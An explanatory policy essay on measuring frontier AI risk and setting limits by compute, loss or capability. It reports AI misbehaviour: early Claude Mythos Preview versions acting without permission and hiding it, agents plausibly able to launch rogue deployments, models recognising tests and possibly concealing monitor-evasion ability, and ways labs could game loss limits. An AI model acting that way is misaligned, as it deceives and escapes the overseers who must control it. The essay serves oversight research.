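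There are signs that assessors are already losing the ability to rely on limited capability, which requires tests that the model can still fail. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR had much better access, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. The models scored near the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability, so the scores could no longer show how far the models' ability exceeded what the tests could measure.

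METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months. METR also acknowledged that any company could have left the exercise without the public learning of it, and that its wish to keep good working relationships affected some of its judgement calls, including how hard it pushed back on redactions.

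Not all critics of Amodei's November essay deny that measurement works on today's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of current systems in practice, leaving aside their economic and social effects. He objects that Amodei asserts without argument that the same operational excellence will be enough later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He supports mandatory testing and outside evaluators, but expects decisions to block a model to involve contested judgement calls, given the current science of risk assessment.

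METR's review supports the critics' view on this point. If the risk is low mainly because the models are weak, the good record so far is poor evidence of how well the safeguards would work on strong models.

### Monitoring and looking inside

Developers can also try to catch problems in use that they missed in testing. They now commonly have one language model monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning, or both. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises the institute's May 2026 report on how such oversight could degrade, which drew on 25 expert interviews. In its own tests of frontier models, the institute then tracked the properties that make models easy to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected. This matters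 when developers combine safeguards, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and a test that judges the same reasoning can fail together. Multiplying their error rates then no longer gives the chance that both fail.

Interpretability could in principle provide evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes. Anthropic applied it to evaluation awareness in September 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found internal patterns that were active when the model seemed to recognise a test. When they weakened these patterns and ran tests again, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. In the notation used above, this is an attempt to measure b directly, by making the model less likely to recognise a test without making the test more realistic. Researchers can't be sure that they have found every pattern involved, or that weakening one has no other effects.

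The company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a more worrying case. On rare occasions, early versions of the model did things they had no permission to do and then apparently hid what they had done. The model's answers and written reasoning sometimes left it unclear whether this was deception or clumsiness. Researchers found that some of the features active during these episodes were associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. They concluded that the early versions had internally represented their own actions as deceptive.

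This was useful because the two readings call for different responses. A clumsy model needs clearer instructions, while a deceptive one may need different training. But interpretability helped explain episodes that people had already found by other means.

Using the same features to search for unknown cases would be much harder. Suppose a deception feature is active in 95% of deceptive episodes and 1% of honest ones, and that one episode in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million episodes, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Investigators could still work through that list, which would be far shorter than the full record. An inactive feature would be weaker evidence than an active one, because Anthropic's researchers have identified only a small part of the concepts that a large model probably contains.

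None of the eight main claims in Anthropic's August report is that researchers have looked inside the models and found the right aims. But Amodei's case for very small risks depends partly on how well developers can look inside models.

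## What to measure when setting limits on training

Developers cannot yet inspect a model to confirm that it has the right aims, so some developers and legislators want to hold back more capable models until better methods exist. A rule that does this needs a quantity that rises with the danger and that officials can measure, ideally before or during training. The main candidates are compute, loss and measured capability. All three are imperfect proxies, because no theory of deep learning converts any of them into a probability of harm.

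### Compute thresholds in the law

Existing laws use compute. None of them forbids a training run, but crossing a threshold gives the developer extra duties.

| Rule | Threshold | Status | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Applies since August 2025 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
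| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Applies since January 2026 | Publish a report when releasing a model, report critical safety incidents |
| President Biden's 2023 executive order | 10^26 FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 | Tell the federal government about training runs and safety test results |

In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can classify a model below that threshold the same way on other grounds, such as its number of users. SB 53 adds a test of company size, under which developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

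*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. For that purpose, a threshold only has to pick out the right companies and models, and compute has practical advantages. An essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter points out that labs decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that it means the same thing at every company. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, since few of them can afford 10^26 FLOP.

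### Why FLOP counts miss more than they used to

When legislators drafted the EU act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model. According to Epoch AI, several changes in how labs train have since weakened that connection.

Reinforcement learning (RL) adds more ability per operation than further pretraining does. OpenAI's o1 at its high reasoning setting scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute. Some of the gain, though, came from letting the model reason for longer. Under California's SB 53, RL operations count towards the total the same as pretraining operations. A lab that pretrained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could add a tenth more in RL and stay under the law's threshold.

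Distillation trains one model to imitate another. Meta trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models partly this way, using a larger model called Behemoth. Rules typically count only the compute used to train the smaller model, although much of its ability comes from the larger one. The version of New York's law that legislators passed in 2025 tried to address this by also covering models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

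Synthetic data raises the same problem. The EU counts the compute that a lab uses to generate such data, while Biden's order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating the data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. But counting this compute still leaves out most of the compute behind the data, which was used to train the model that generated it. A model with 200 billion active parameters would use about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. Training that model on 20 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, sixty times as much.

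Training totals leave out some contributions to a model's performance. Labs train separate reward models to score attempts during RL, and current rules don't count that compute. Developers also give finished models search tools and coding software, which can raise the models' scores without further training.

Algorithmic progress would make a fixed threshold less effective even if labs still trained models as they did in 2023. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train takes about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. To keep the rule covering models of the same ability, legislators would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months, and to 10^24 after another 15. A run of 10^24 FLOP cost about $1.4 million at 2024 prices, so the rule would soon cover many companies that legislators never meant to regulate.

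Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so they fall outside the definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53, even though some were the most capable of their time. The EU's rule would still cover any that took more than 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic because of its largest models, but it would not cover a rival that never trained anything above 10^26 FLOP, however high its revenue or capable its models. Singer and colleagues list which companies the law should cover among the choices that California still has to make.

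Legislators could consider a company's spending as well as the compute used to train its models. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 in California in December 2026. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic spends that much on compute in a few weeks, so making its models more efficient would not exempt it unless it also cut its spending below the threshold.

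### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Pachocki proposed loss as an alternative measure when he published OpenAI's figures in November 2026. He expects further transformative capabilities as models reach a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. The company's best reported model is at 0.76. He also expects audits to become less reliable as models get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained.

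He wants developers to have agreed, by the time anyone first uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to attack each other's safety arguments. He also wants "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. As an example of that milestone, he suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He does not propose 0.70 or any other number as the first limit, and OpenAI staff soon clarified that they were not making a specific proposal.

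If a lab finds a way to pretrain an equally good model with a sixth of the compute, the training run uses fewer FLOPs but reaches the same loss. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone. Labs also see the loss throughout pretraining, so they could stop a run as it approached a limit.

### Comparing losses across tokenizers

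A shared limit requires a measure that is comparable across labs, but loss per token depends on how a tokenizer divides the text. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and would bring its models closer to any fixed limit.

Suppose two labs test their models on the same 1,000-byte text, and one tokenizer cuts it into more pieces.

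| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token, in nats | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total for the text, in nats | 200 | 208 |
| Loss per byte, in nats | 0.200 | 0.208 |

Lab B's model has the lower loss per token but compresses the text worse. A limit of 0.70 nats per token would therefore forbid Lab B's model and allow Lab A's better one. Lab A could keep improving its model until the total loss reached 175 nats, whereas Lab B would have had to stop at 224.

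Counting per byte solves this problem, since the text has 1,000 bytes whichever tokenizer a lab uses. A limit of 0.19 nats per byte would set the same total for both labs. OpenAI staff answered the objection by saying that adjusting for tokenizers is not hard, and they are right.

Agreeing on the text used to measure loss is harder. Raschka notes that the choice of text would matter even if losses were measured per byte. A lab that trains heavily on code will do better on a code sample than an equally able lab that trains on more prose. oaoage reports that only the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are comparable, because each lab measured loss on its own code.

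Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could build a shared test set fairly easily. The body would have to keep the text secret and replace it often, because a model that had trained on the test would appear to have crossed a limit it had not reached. Ivanov's comparison of open models shows that some of this is practical, since it used text written after all the models had finished training.

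Even a fair comparison of losses can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows for perplexity. Suppose two models each choose between two options ten times. The first gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 every time, so it is always right and has a loss of 0.51. The second gives the correct option 0.99 nine times and 0.2 once, so it makes one mistake but has a lower loss of 0.17. Averaging over large texts makes such reversals less likely when the models are very different, but two models close to a limit could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

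### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and agreed that labs should share measures for pacing development. He wants to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three drawbacks he sees in using loss for this.

One problem with setting limits on loss is that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's capability index.

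Another problem with using loss to set limits is that labs could easily make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. Larsen and colleagues give a crude example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would have an infinite loss on any text that contains one. A less extreme version would also work. If one token in 1,000 contains a Z and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of e^(−100), they add 0.1 nats to the average, enough to turn a loss of 0.68 into 0.78.

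Auditors could catch this by inspecting the training code and data, or by training the model briefly to see whether a much lower loss returns. Other cases would be harder to judge, because a lab might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to use an unusual tokenizer, and either could change the loss. Davidmanheim still thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most alternatives. That seems fair, since it is far easier to train a model to do badly on a particular test than to manipulate its pretraining loss.

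Kaplan also worries that limits on pretraining would push labs towards RL, which he thinks carries more risk of misalignment. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments (simulated practice tasks), and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. In the o3 experiment, the model followed the grader's preferences more as its RL continued, which also supports Kaplan's concern. But labs already have strong reasons to expand RL, so it is unclear how much further a limit on loss would push them.

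Larsen and colleagues describe a further problem they call overhang. During a pause in pretraining, researchers would keep finding better methods without using them in large models. If methods improve sixfold a year, a lab that resumed after one year could jump ahead as if it had six times the compute. A rival that stole the methods could make that jump earlier. Larsen and colleagues still support limits on loss, because delay gives time for safety work and a first standard could be improved later.

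### Measuring capability directly

Kaplan suggests that, alongside loss, labs track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to 凤凰网, he thinks these measures could work with the waiting period in Amodei's legislative plan, during which a lab would not use its newest frontier-advancing model to build a stronger one.

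Scores on a capability index, or on a test of whether a model can evade a monitor, are closer to what people fear than FLOP or nats are. A capability index would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, and evading a monitor is a recognisable danger. But both are harder to measure.

Capability tests come after the training that a limit is supposed to govern. By the time a lab learns that a model has exceeded the limit, the model already exists, and someone could steal it or use it inside the company. Labs can test unfinished versions, but later RL and new tools can raise their ability considerably. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend on the company's own index. A regulator who had forecast its score from that trend, with a five-point margin, would have discovered the error only by testing the finished model.

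Tests also become less useful over time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. When models score near a test's maximum, a limit set above that maximum has no effect. A developer could write harder tests, but it would have to do so faster than models improve, and someone would have to judge which score on each new test is dangerous.

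The ability to evade a monitor is especially hard to test, because a model that could hide its behaviour might also hide how well it can do so. A high score would be evidence that the model can evade the monitor, but a low score could mean either that it cannot or that it hid its ability during the test.

The effect of AI on the speed of research is even harder to measure. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at about 2x but would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x, so nobody could tell whether Anthropic had crossed a limit set at 2x. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders would need regular access to such evidence to enforce a rule. In its measurement proposal, Anthropic says it plans to provide some of this access by giving evaluators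 from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

### Limiting research instead of models

Other proposals restrict the work that produces models, so that no one has to rate each model. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. The limit would cover experiments as well as final training runs, so a company could not avoid it by training smaller models.

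Deciding which activities count toward a limit is hard. The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, but then companies could not use spare compute for safety research or for serving the public. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some activities, while accepting that the boundary will be fuzzy. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss actual capabilities research, since companies would have an incentive to relabel it as exempt work.

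SB 27 would write a version of this into law from April 2027. It would cap the percentage of a very large developer's compute that goes to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents. It would also impose a waiting period after each change to a frontier model's weights, during which the developer could keep training and testing the model, sell it to customers or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bill could also lead to absolute limits on capability, which the government would adjust over time. He supports the bill, though he says that a year earlier he would have worried too much about how the state might implement it. Lifland and colleagues also support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

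A cap on the percentage of compute that goes to research does not limit the amount, because the total can grow. If a company's total compute quadrupled every year and a rule halved the share going to research, its research compute would return to the original amount in six months, though it would still be half of what it would have been without the cap. In the economic model that Tadepalli used for Anthropic, halving research compute with labour unchanged would slow progress to about 73% of its former pace. The actual slowdown could be larger, because the cap also covers AI agents, which supply some of the labour.

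### How much each limit has to predict

A compute threshold that only triggers disclosure rests on the mild assumption that dangerous models will mostly be among those trained with the most compute. The 2026 Claude models already make this doubtful at 10^26 FLOP, though it may still hold at 10^25. A ceiling on the compute of single runs would need a much stronger assumption, because it would slow progress only to the extent that progress depends on larger runs. If efficiency rises sixfold a year and training compute would otherwise have risen fivefold, the ceiling leaves 53% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a log scale.

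A ceiling on loss would do more to limit progress from better pretraining, but not from better RL. Ivanov estimates that it could at most halve the speed of progress, if findings from open models also apply to closed frontier models. Setting the ceiling just before models become dangerous would require forecasting which abilities appear at which loss, and Pachocki says he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Larsen and colleagues answer that the exact number matters little because they want AI development to slow down now. They are right that a limit meant to gain time can work even if it is only roughly in the right place. Anyone who thinks present models are safe enough to build on would need a better reason to choose a particular number.

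Limits based on measured capability don't require a scaling law if they govern only how a lab uses a finished model. They do require tests that are hard enough to measure the model's full capability and that the model can't detect as tests. A fixed waiting period or a cap on research compute requires neither a forecast nor a good test for each model, so these rules are the easiest to apply while there is no theory.

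They leave open when to let development speed up again. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman, who favours compute caps and waiting periods, objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that people are unlikely to find a way soon. Pachocki's milestone has the same difficulty, since someone would have to decide whether a new kind of monitor worked on models more capable than any it had been tried on.
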